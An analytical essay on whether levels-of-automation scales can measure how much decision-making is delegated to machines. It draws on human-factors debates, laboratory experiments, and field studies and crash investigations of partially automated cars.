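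The 2000 list has no level for editing a suggestion. If an operator rewrites part of a computer's suggested plan and the computer then executes it, one rater could call this level 5, because a human approved what the computer executed. Another could choose a lower level, because the operator changed the plan first.

The footstep plan is easier to place in Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, which includes levels where the human and computer share a function. It fits fairly well under Blended Decision Making, where the two share both generating and selecting options. But it would fit equally well if the operator had moved eleven of the twelve steps, or had looked at the plan and moved none.

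Interdependence analysis would record what the operator needs in order to contribute. The operator has to see the planned steps and the loose block, know roughly how the robot will react to a change, and be able to move a step. An inspector could look for the same things at a bank. An officer who cannot see the income figures behind a refusal, or who can approve it but not alter it, can't help much with the decision. Such findings are useful evidence about whether the stated level is accurate, but the method doesn't rank whole systems, and a regulator who adopted it would have a table for each system instead of a number.

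*Unsafe At Any Level* quotes the human-factors researcher John Lee's warning that assigning functions to automation does not simply replace people, but creates new functions for those who remain. A loan officer who used to decide applications, for example, may now watch a list of pending refusals. Raters could disagree about whether the officer makes a decision each time they leave a refusal alone.

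### Permission, ability and information

NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. Because a mistake would have been so serious, a large team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues use this case to separate two meanings of autonomy: *self-sufficiency*, a machine's ability to manage by itself, and *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control. A rater who graded the rovers' abilities would place them much higher on the scale than one who graded their permission to act.

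Some researchers conclude that the levels are not consistently ordinal, because a machine can be low on one of two dimensions and high on the other. For example, loan software can perform badly but still refuse applications without supervision.

If delegation means *letting* a machine decide, though, a regulator can grade systems by how much they are permitted to decide. The rovers then rank low and the bad loan software ranks high, as they should. The grades would not reflect how well the software works, but the regulator could measure that separately.

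Permission can still be hard to establish. Suppose the software only recommends an answer, but the bank's policy obliges officers to follow it. A rater who examines the software would record level 4, while one who reads the policy would record a much higher level because the officer has no real authority over the decision.

Information causes more trouble, because levels 7 to 9 differ only in how the person gets it. A refusal that an officer can look up is at level 8 even if nobody at the bank has permission to change it. An informed person is often better placed to intervene, as supporters of the scale can argue, but the level doesn't show whether that person is able to.

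### Cutting a continuum into steps

Level 6 gives the human "a restricted time" to veto. A bank could cut the time its officers have to stop a loan refusal from ten hours to ten seconds and remain at level 6, with the same $D$. One inspector might apply the wording literally and record level 6, while another might decide that nobody can read a loan file in ten seconds and record level 7.

Level 3 is ambiguous in the same way. Software that narrows the selection "down to a few" might show three answers or eight, and the scale doesn't specify a maximum.

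In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) describes a general concern about levels that Christopher Miller raised in 2018. Miller accepted that dividing a complex problem into levels can reveal some of the causal relationships between automation and human performance, but said it also loses details that designers need. He wanted designers to consider how people and machines negotiate who does what, and whether they understand the task in the same way.

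Any scale with steps loses detail. Regulators can accept this in tax bands and speed limits because income and speed are measured in continuous units, so everyone knows exactly where a band ends. Delegation has no such unit. A regulator could supply one for some steps, for example by defining level 6 as a veto period of at least ten minutes during working hours. An equivalent is harder to find for the step from suggesting one answer to offering a few.

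### The 2018 debate

Miller was replying to a paper by David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the ten-level taxonomy. Kaber's paper opened a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, and commentaries from about a dozen researchers and teams followed it.

Kaber set out several criticisms of levels, including that they don't identify who is responsible for outcomes and don't address the right design question, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. He still wanted to keep them, and Jamieson and Skraaning report two of his reasons, that levels are "handy" and that human-factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers. He acknowledged that individual experiments on levels had produced conflicting results. To address this, he proposed describing in more detail how people respond at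 each level, and he tried this on the SAE driving levels.

EE World quotes Sheridan, who helped start the tradition, as arguing that a science of dividing functions between humans and automation "may be an unachievable objective", and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. His argument concerns how to choose a level, not whether anyone can recognise one.

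Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the stage-by-level model, defended it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. His version centres on the *degree of automation*, a single ordering in which later stages and higher levels both count as more automation. This is closer to what a regulator wants than a profile is, but it doesn't settle every comparison, because a high level at an early stage and a low level at a late stage could still be ranked either way.

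Mica Endsley thought that levels were useful but that designers needed a broader model, in which the level is one variable among many. Her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treat the level as one of three choices, along with which function to automate and when. This format would also suit a regulator's records. An entry such as "refusing loans, weekdays, level 5" would remove much of the ambiguity about drones and queues, but the problems with the wording of the levels would remain.

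The least sympathetic reply came from Jamieson and Skraaning. Kaber had warned against discarding the concept of levels along with its flaws, and they replied that after 65 years it was still failing to thrive. Much of their case is the empirical claim that levels predict human performance poorly in realistic settings. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker explained two of the ten-level scales and asked whether anyone present found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. The speaker, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, later explained that his technical group considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

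Most of the other commentaries, as Kaber summarises them, were about design too. Catherine Burns thought levels might not keep up with rapid system development. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does what, while a designer of flexible teams needs to know who *can* do what. But a description of who does what is roughly right for a regulator who wants to record what happened.

Mary Cummings, a critic of levels, said they have no use in design beyond classifying systems. This almost endorses the regulator's purpose, which is classification. The claim that levels fail even at classification rests mainly on the experience of airlines and process plants, and on the arguments of Bradshaw and colleagues.

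Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate the obvious fix of using several hierarchies, for different stages or functions, and letting the levels vary with circumstances. They worry that this would only describe unique situations, without general predictions to help a designer. A regulator needs predictions less and might be content with accurate descriptions, but if every system's description is unique, adding them up requires even more weights.

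### High automation and high human control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues against putting human control and automation at opposite ends of a single scale. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, he plots them as separate dimensions, so a system can be high or low on each.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Shneiderman's goal for complex, poorly understood tasks |
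| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

He argues that good design can deliver both. A surgical robot, for instance, can help a surgeon make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. People who use cameras and lifts appreciate the automation but still think of themselves as operating the device.

A camera is a good test of whether this defeats a one-dimensional measure. Suppose a photographer takes ten pictures with a manual camera, choosing the subject, focus and exposure each time, which makes 30 decisions. With an automatic camera, the photographer takes 50 pictures and chooses only the subjects, so the photographer makes 50 decisions and the camera makes 100. Both totals have gone up, as Shneiderman would expect. With equal weights, $D$ has risen from 0 to 0.67, which is the correct *share* of decisions delegated,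 because either the photographer or the camera made each one.

Shneiderman's examples are therefore evidence against giving the whole camera one level, but not against averaging over its decisions. The land mine supports $D$ even more strongly. Whoever lays a mine completely delegates the decision about when to explode and whom to kill, so a delegation measure should give it the maximum score. Shneiderman rates it low on automation, presumably because it is a simple device.

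His argument is a stronger objection to the scale when a single decision is both automated and under human control. Suppose software refuses a loan and informs the officer. At one bank, the officer can reverse the refusal with a click and rewrite the software's rules. At another, the officer can do neither. Both banks are at level 7 and score 0.67, although people at the first have far more control.

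A regulator therefore cannot treat $1-D$ as a measure of human control. If a cap is meant to keep people in charge, the regulator would need to record separately whether they can set the rules and undo the results. Otherwise a company could comply by adding approval clicks while removing its officers' power to change anything afterwards.

### Do raters agree in practice?

These cases show how careful raters *could* disagree. To find out how often they do, researchers would need to have several people independently rate the same real systems on one of the classic scales.

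Studies of how well raters agree when assigning levels are hard to find. Agreement figures have been published for newer schemes, such as the AutoGen ratings and the Agent Delegability Index, but there seems to be no well-known coefficient for the ten-level lists, the stage-by-level model or the SAE levels. Low agreement would have helped critics of levels and high agreement would have helped defenders, but the critics Jamieson and Skraaning rely on practitioners' experience instead.

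The nearest evidence is about how well experts agree on the state of a nuclear plant, rather than on levels of automation. *Inter-rater reliability of query/probe-based techniques for measuring situation awareness* describes trials in a full-scale simulator, in which process experts answered questions about the plant. Researchers use such answers as a reference for scoring how well operators understand what is going on. The experts reached only "moderate" agreement, although the questions seemed direct, and agreement differed significantly between pairs of experts. Questions about who really makes a decision are probably no easier, but this study didn't test them.

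The size of the disagreement matters more because a bank usually handles most of its loans under one procedure. If one inspector rates that procedure level 6 and another rates it level 7, they disagree about the whole loan book, and their values of $D$ differ by 0.11. Across thousands of unrelated decisions, ratings that were too high would tend to cancel out ratings that were too low.

A regulator could find out fairly cheaply whether inspectors apply the levels consistently by asking ten of them to rate the same 30 loan procedures independently. The study would be more useful if it reported how often they disagreed at each boundary between levels, not just one overall coefficient. A rule that limits decisions at level 7 or above would be little affected if inspectors confused levels 2 and 3, but it would be unworkable if they couldn't tell a ten-second veto from no veto.

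## Experiments on levels and human performance

Inspectors who always agreed on the level of a loan procedure would still not know how far apart the levels are. Experiments might help, because a researcher can give people the same task at several levels and measure how well they do. If the effects grow steadily from the bottom of the scale to the top, the order of the levels reflects a real difference in how people perform at them. Researchers could even use the size of the effects to score the levels.

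Researchers usually measure workload, situation awareness, and performance both while the automation works and after it fails. To test awareness, they often freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask people about what they were just looking at. Christopher Wickens and others expect that as automation increases, people will perform better and work less hard while it runs, but understand less of what is going on and cope worse when it fails. They call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

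### Car routes and moving targets

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had students choose routes in a car-navigation task. They compared five arrangements in which students worked unaided, received recommendations from an expert system, approved its choices, could veto its choices, or left everything to it. These correspond roughly to levels 1, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on the 2000 list. The expert system then failed, and the students had to decide by themselves.

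Students with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. The slowdown was greatest after full automation and smaller after intermediate levels, which is about the best evidence available for the order of the levels. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people absorb less when they watch decisions being made than when they make them.

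Four years later Endsley and Kaber tested their own ten-level taxonomy, and the order of the levels held up much less well. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty students had to eliminate moving targets on a radar-like screen, and the automation failed several times. Endsley and Kaber reported the results by function (generating options, selecting one, implementing it), and the taxonomy shows which levels each result applies to.

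| Result | Levels concerned | Where it departs from the order |
|---|---|---|
| Automating the implementing helped performance most, while everything worked | Computer implements alone at 3 and 5 to 10 | Much of the benefit should arrive by level 3, and level 4 gives some of it back |
| Performance fell when human and computer generated options jointly | 4, 5, 6 and 8 | Levels 3 and 7 avoid this cost, although each is just below a level that has it |
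| Recovery was worse when the human had no part in implementing | 3 and 5 to 10 | Level 4 should recover better than level 3 |
| Workload was lower and awareness higher when the computer selected | 8, 9 and 10 | Awareness rises near the top, where the lumberjack effect predicts a loss |

A regulator could not apply the cumulative-share rule to scores taken from this experiment, because the scores would not preserve the order of the levels. Scores based on recovery would probably put level 3 above level 4, and scores based on lost awareness would put level 8, where the computer makes the choice, below level 5, where the human does.

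### Eighteen experiments in one ranking

Experiments like these are small, and their results conflict. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. They searched for experiments from 1990 onwards that compared at least two degrees of automation.

To compare very different systems, Onnasch and her co-authors ranked the arrangements within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at rank 0. For example, hospital software that diagnoses a patient and recommends a treatment ranks above software that only diagnoses. Onnasch produced the rankings, and two of her co-authors checked them.

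None of the 18 experiments compared a high level at an early stage with a low level at a late one, which is the case this ordering leaves open. Onnasch and her colleagues wrote that settling it would require putting stages and levels on an interval or ratio scale, and they had no confidence that anyone had done this or could. A regulator who wants $D$ needs such a scale.

They then ranked the results too, treating arrangements as tied unless they differed significantly, and measured how far the two rankings agreed. Their measure was Kendall's tau. With $p$ pairs of arrangements, of which $a$ agree with the expected order, $b$ contradict it and $t$ have tied results,

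$$\tau = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{p\,(p-t)}}.$$

Suppose an experiment compares three arrangements, and the most automated one performs best while the other two tie. Then $p$ = 3, $a$ = 2, $b$ = 0 and $t$ = 1, so $\tau$ = 2/√6 = 0.82. $\tau$ is the same whether the best arrangement was 5% better or twice as good.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, no difference in 3, worse in 1 |
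| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, no worse in 4 |
| Performance on a second task | 8 | +0.29 | Better in 3, no difference in 5 |
| Second task after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | No difference |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no difference in 4, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, no difference in 4, higher in 2 |

The averages are all in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, except the one for the second task after a breakdown, which only three experiments measured. The result in the first row is solid. The others are weaker, and the workload average isn't significant even at the lenient 10% level used in the analysis. That may be partly due to an error in the table, which gives Endsley and Kaber's experiment a tau of +0.80 for workload. This means that workload rose with automation, which is hard to reconcile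 with their report of lower workload when the computer did the selecting. With that sign reversed, the average would be −0.38 and easily significant at the 10% level.

The awareness row also has a problem of definition. Onnasch and her colleagues counted certain errors, such as following bad advice without noticing, as signs of lost awareness. That was a practical way to include more experiments, but some of the "awareness" data are therefore performance data.

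In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, tau was −0.84 for both recovery and awareness. With five arrangements, this value means that three tied and every other comparison went in the expected direction. So even in one of the most orderly experiments in the set, the five levels fell into only three distinct ranks.

### The step from analysing to choosing

An extra analysis covered six experiments, each of which included some arrangements that only helped people gather or analyse information and others that also helped them choose or carry out an action. Adding this second kind of help seemed to make the trade-off much sharper. The average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

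Onnasch and her colleagues suggest that people who choose an action themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, just as people remember words they came up with better than words they read. They recommend keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from a breakdown matters. They also doubt the popular advice that medium automation is best, because each step up seems to add some risk.

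If the boundary between analysis and decision is real, nearly all of the ten-level list lies beyond it, because the list grades decisions. A display that marks an applicant's debts in red is still analysis, but software that displays "refuse" has already crossed the boundary, at level 4. Scores based on this finding would rise steeply at the bottom of the list and then flatten out, whereas most people would intuitively place the big step later, when the officer's approval turns into a veto.

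Judging by the table of individual results, however, the −0.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both. The other seven experiments with such data average about −0.17. Onnasch and her colleagues also looked for the boundary after seeing the main results. It is a good hypothesis, but I would not use it to justify a tax band.

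### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four and found hardly any pattern. Airline pilots did better with more automation. Air traffic controllers showed no significant difference on any of the six measures. One group of military personnel did worse with more automation, even when the automation was working, and another did neither better nor worse. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the meta-analysis may hold for tasks that students can learn in a few hours, and that it is of very little use to designers of complex systems.

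Endsley replies that these experiments were too small to show much. One had six participants and another had three at each level. She also points out that several of the non-significant trends were in the expected direction.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four of the Halden Reactor Project's studies of simulated power plants. In one, from 2009, software took a reactor from a cold start to half power while the operators dealt with system failures. The researchers used performance data, interviews, video and the judgment of process experts to look for moments when operators had lost track. They found 17 probable cases, but when they examined these more closely, they did not find the expected loss of performance. The study looked only at a high level of automation, so it cannot show how levels compare.

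The 1998 study comes closest to what a regulator would have to do. Three experts had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the ratings from records of how many automatic devices had been active in each scenario, and for how long. One index added up the activity of controllers, protection systems and automatic programs, then subtracted the manual interventions. Others used durations, combined durations with counts, or ignored the manual interventions. None of the indices reproduced the experts' ratings, and the researchers could give a scenario almost any classification by choosing the formula.

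They took this to suggest that levels may be an abstraction with no basis in reality. A less drastic reading is that activity is a poor measure of delegation. A protection system that shuts down a reactor in two seconds may matter more than a controller that adjusts a temperature all day. Neither a count nor a duration reflects that, so the weights have to be based on something else.

The other two studies, both from 2002, compared several degrees of automation in software that guides operators through written procedures. In the first, which used a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures, but the automation did not affect their awareness, workload or handling of failures. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they were free to ignore the software.

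Jamieson and Skraaning published the second in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight licensed crews worked through realistic procedures manually and with three degrees of automation. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Neither workload nor the handling of failures changed significantly.

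### The dispute over the nuclear study

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections.

Their main objection was that the crews faced a faulty valve in the plant while the procedure software kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns cases where the software itself breaks down or gives bad advice, and software that helps with faults might well improve the handling of a stuck valve. Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens, disagreed on this point because she thought the valve fault was typical of real automation failures.

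The second objection was to the awareness questionnaire, which asked crews how important various plant readings were. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This seems right to me, and it weakens the study's most striking result.

The crews had also reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed this. Finally, eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference, and the study could not test for a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during failures because it did not measure the former.

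In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. They saw no reason to treat a null result as uninformative, and suspected that the effects are trivially small outside the laboratory. When Endsley called the questionnaire unvalidated in 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson replied that nobody has a sufficiently validated measure of awareness for process control.

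A null result from eight crews is weak evidence that an effect doesn't exist. But the dispute leaves very little evidence from professionals that the effect exists at a size that could be turned into a score, and a regulator would need that evidence to use such scores.

The two camps agree that most experiments use unrealistic failures. Typically the automation stops working for no apparent reason, at random moments, several times an hour. Skraaning and Jamieson cite Kanaan and Donmez's review of 164 driving studies, which found only two with failures caused by interactions among several systems. If people respond differently to different kinds of failure, a level might need a separate score for each kind.

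### Recent experiments and AI

*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) compared two neighbouring levels of automation in an emergency procedure. Under management by consent, the software acted when the operator told it to. Under management by exception, it acted on its own unless particular circumstances arose, though the operator could intervene. The same students, all novices, worked at both levels.

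The students felt more rushed at the higher level, although it should have been easier. Their ratings of time pressure rose from 19 to 28 out of 100, while overall workload did not change significantly (22 to 25). They responded about a fifth faster to a second task, so they may have had more attention to spare. A regulator who scored the step from consent to exception by the workload it saves could get a positive or a negative number, depending on the measure used.

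Schreck and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier experiment that had no automation. Overall workload was 31 in that experiment. It was about 8 points lower with management by consent, then rose slightly with management by exception. The comparison is rough because the earlier participants worked in crews of three and did the steps in a different order, but it is another case where the effects don't increase steadily with the level of automation.

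Language models are harder to fit into this kind of experiment. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that generative AI automates all four stages at once. Someone who asks a chatbot about a loan offer may get a search for better rates, a comparison, a recommendation and a finished letter in a single reply. The commentary points out that researchers established the classic effects with trained operators in narrow fields, whereas nearly a billion people now use generative AI, mostly without training. It leaves open whether the effects persist, grow or change for these users.

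The participants described as trained were students with a few hours' practice, so the gap may be smaller than the commentary suggests. The other difficulty is more serious for measurement. To measure how much the deciding stage contributes, an experimenter has to hold the other three stages constant. With a chatbot, this means restricting what it does, for instance by letting it compare offers but never recommend one. Users can often get around such a restriction by asking one more question.

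### Order, equal steps or a threshold

The experiments support the order of the levels best for routine performance, which improved with more automation in 12 of 16. Support for the order is much weaker for awareness and recovery. The meta-analysis cannot show whether the steps between levels are equal, because it converted every result to ranks.

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviewed experiments on adaptive cruise control and on highly automated driving, which lets drivers do other things. Average workload was 43.5 out of 100 for manual driving, 38.6 with cruise control and 22.7 with high automation. Compared with manual driving, drivers completed 12% more tasks on an in-car screen with cruise control and 161% more with high automation.

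If manual driving scores 0 and highly automated driving scores 1, these figures place cruise control in between.

| Basis for the score | Score of adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced SAE levels, with high automation taken as Level 3 | 0.33 |
| Reduction in workload | 0.24 |
| Extra tasks completed | 0.07 |

Both sets of data suggest a small first step and a large second one, which looks more like a threshold than a series of even steps. But they place cruise control at quite different points, and the experiments don't establish which set measures delegation. Later work on partial automation, SAE's Level 2, does not help much. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting about the same workload as in manual driving.

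This threshold also differs from the one in the 2014 meta-analysis, so a single set of scores could not reproduce both. In driving, the large step seems to come when drivers no longer have to watch the road, whereas in the laboratory experiments it came when software started to choose actions, even if people still had to watch.

Awareness is even less suitable as a basis, because it can rise or fall at the same level of automation. Drivers with either kind of automation can notice more of their surroundings than manual drivers if they are motivated to look, and less if they are busy with something else. Endsley explains conflicting results similarly, arguing that automation frees attention and that the effect on awareness depends on how people use that attention. Her 1999 experiment had no second task, which may be why awareness rose there.

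Researchers also disagree about how closely awareness and performance are related. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025) defends the concept of awareness against critics and puts the average correlation across studies at 0.46. Even at that figure, awareness accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in performance, so scores based on one could differ greatly from scores based on the other.

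Even if measured better, these effects would not show how much has been delegated, because they are effects on people, while delegation concerns who decides. An officer who works unaided but half asleep has poor awareness and has delegated nothing. Now suppose a bank's software refuses loans by itself, and the bank quizzes its officers weekly on the refused files. The officers would know the files better and would probably cope better if the software crashed. A score based on either effect would fall, and so would the bank's $D$, although the software would still refuse the same applicants without asking anyone.

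## Stated levels and actual control in systems in use

A level describes what a person is allowed to do. At level 6 of the ten-level list published in 2000, for example, a bank officer may stop a loan refusal before it goes out at five o'clock. The bank's system stays at level 6 whether the officer stops a hundred refusals a day or leaves without reviewing any. Laboratory experiments on awareness can't show how often people use such rights in practice, because a student who has come in for an hour to supervise a screen will probably do so. Better evidence comes from systems in ordinary use, mostly cars and coding agents.

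### A veto used once in 10,000 refusals

Suppose software at each of two banks refuses 10,000 applications a year, and officers at each bank veto one refusal. At the first bank, officers opened every file and disagreed once. At the second, they opened 400 files, and the only veto came from an officer who happened to recognise the applicant's name. Both banks are at level 6 and, with evenly spaced scores, have a delegation quantity $D$ of 0.56.

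A regulator who knew about the unopened files could count them at level 7, where the software acts and then informs the officer. The second bank's $D$ would become (400 × 5/9 + 9,600 × 6/9)/10,000 = 0.66. The correction is modest, even though nobody looked at 96% of the refusals, because levels 6 and 7 are adjacent. Even spacing therefore gives similar scores to a veto that officers use carefully and one they ignore.

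The right to stop a decision is still useful even if staff never normally use it. If a faulty data feed made the software refuse every applicant one morning, the second bank could stop the letters before five, while a bank at level 7 could respond only after they had gone out. A regulator therefore has reason to record both whether staff have this right and how often they use it, since the level shows only whether they have it.

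### What owners of Level 2 cars believe

An SAE Level 2 system requires the driver to watch the road. It stays at Level 2 even if the driver stops watching, because the level is based on how the system was designed to be used.

In 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, asked about 200 regular users of each of three Level 2 systems how they saw their role in this arrangement (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*). One of the systems, General Motors' Super Cruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in some conditions. The other two, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot, required hands on the wheel.

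| Share of users who... | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| are comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| text at least sometimes with the system off | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| text at least sometimes with the system on | 49% | 19% | 44% |
| think texting is safe with the system on | 60% | 14% | 32% |
| think looking away for more than a few seconds is safe with the system on | 76% | 27% | 36% |

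All three systems get 0.4 when scores are evenly spaced. However, about half of the Super Cruise users but only an eighth of the ProPILOT users were comfortable with a role that SAE reserves for Level 3 and above. Most of the drivers in each group who were comfortable with it were thinking of free-flowing motorways, so they had at least some idea of a limited domain.

The survey cannot separate the effect of the car from the effect of its owner. Super Cruise owners were older than Autopilot owners, and people who buy a hands-free system may already want to do something else with their hands. For the first row, Mueller and her co-authors asked whether drivers had *ever* felt comfortable letting the car drive unsupervised, not whether they had done so. A driver could say yes with a single empty motorway in mind. The headline of IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated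 vehicles as self-driving* (2022) goes further than that question because it describes behaviour.

Some of the answers are also hard to take literally. Six per cent of the Autopilot users, about a dozen people, reported that they sleep at least sometimes while driving with the system *off*. Some of them probably answered carelessly.

Some Level 2 systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others let the driver steer a little and then carry on. The SAE levels do not distinguish between these designs, but a later IIHS study, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), suggests that the difference matters. Drivers used to systems that switch off were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in awkward situations.

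### A month with a borrowed car

Observing drivers avoids the problem of careless answers. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab ran studies in which they lent volunteers cars fitted with recording equipment for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two of them.

In one trial, 29 people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when they drove unassisted. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the paper on this trial, splits the drivers into groups of 10, 10 and 9. The first two groups were more likely to be distracted or to drive hands-free in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group started at a high level and stayed there, and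 its drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist. The researchers changed both the software and the recruitment between groups, so they could not tell why the groups differed.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers with adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually, whereas drivers with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 feature, were. The driver's formal duty to watch the road is the same at both levels, but people seem to give up more at Level 2 than the steering they are supposed to give up.

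The second study is more useful to a regulator because it shows what happens to a measure of attention once people learn how it works. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention only with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car showed a reminder, then sounded louder alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

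The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within three seconds by nudging the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose 26%, while escalated warnings fell 64%.

The cameras showed that in the seconds around each reminder, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things. They had learned what input the sensor needed, and once the alerts stopped they took their hands off the wheel again sooner than before. The escalations alone would have given the false impression that the drivers had become much more attentive.

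The sample was small, with only fourteen drivers, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The sensor also produced many false alarms, since about half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. But the mechanism is plausible and could also apply in an office. If a bank logs a click as proof of review, its officers could learn to click without reviewing.

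Even cameras record only eyes and hands. A driver can stare straight ahead and be thinking about dinner.

### Crashes on Autopilot and BlueCruise

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent more than two years on whether Autopilot kept drivers engaged. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed the main investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

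- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example on wet surfaces.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with permissive automation, and that this led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

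The 211 frontal crashes are the expected kind of mismatch, in which the driver is responsible for watching but isn't. The 111 accidental switch-offs are a mismatch in the other direction. The car would get a lower level because the person was logged as steering, though the driver may well have believed the car was still steering. Recording the level correctly would make $D$ fall just when nobody was in control.

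Hands on the wheel are weak evidence as well. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 crashes, from an earlier stage of the inquiry, in which the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel. In all of them, the driver took no evasive action in the two to five seconds before the crash.

Newer cars watch the driver's eyes, and the best account of how that can fail comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but doesn't write the rules. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two collisions in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on some roads. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles per hour struck a stationary Honda and killed its driver. The Ford's camera had recorded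 where its driver was looking in the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central display | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central display | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central display | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver watched the road for one second out of five, and the monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It issued a warning only after five unbroken seconds of looking away, and any glance at the road restarted the count. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. A survey would have recorded that answer, which matched the monitoring log.

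The other crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The driver was impaired and speeding, and was probably holding a phone on top of the steering wheel. When investigators put someone in the same position in a similar car, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the windscreen.

For a regulator who wants to compute $D$ from driving logs, the more important finding of the same investigation may be that no US rule requires cars to record whether a Level 2 system is on. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the BlueCruise data recorded nothing about the crash, and the continuous data that Ford collects remotely stopped five and a half minutes before it. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established which mode either car was in. Since 2022, the EU has required new models to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash,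 but this would not cover ordinary driving.

Crash files can't show how common inattention is, because they leave out drivers who look away without crashing. The newest evidence on Tesla can't show this either. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a member of Congress cited 43 videos, 17 of them from that year, of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. The videos show that the cars' safeguards don't always prevent drivers from falling asleep, but the number of videos depends on who happened to be filming. NHTSA also has two open investigations into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires constant supervision despite its name.

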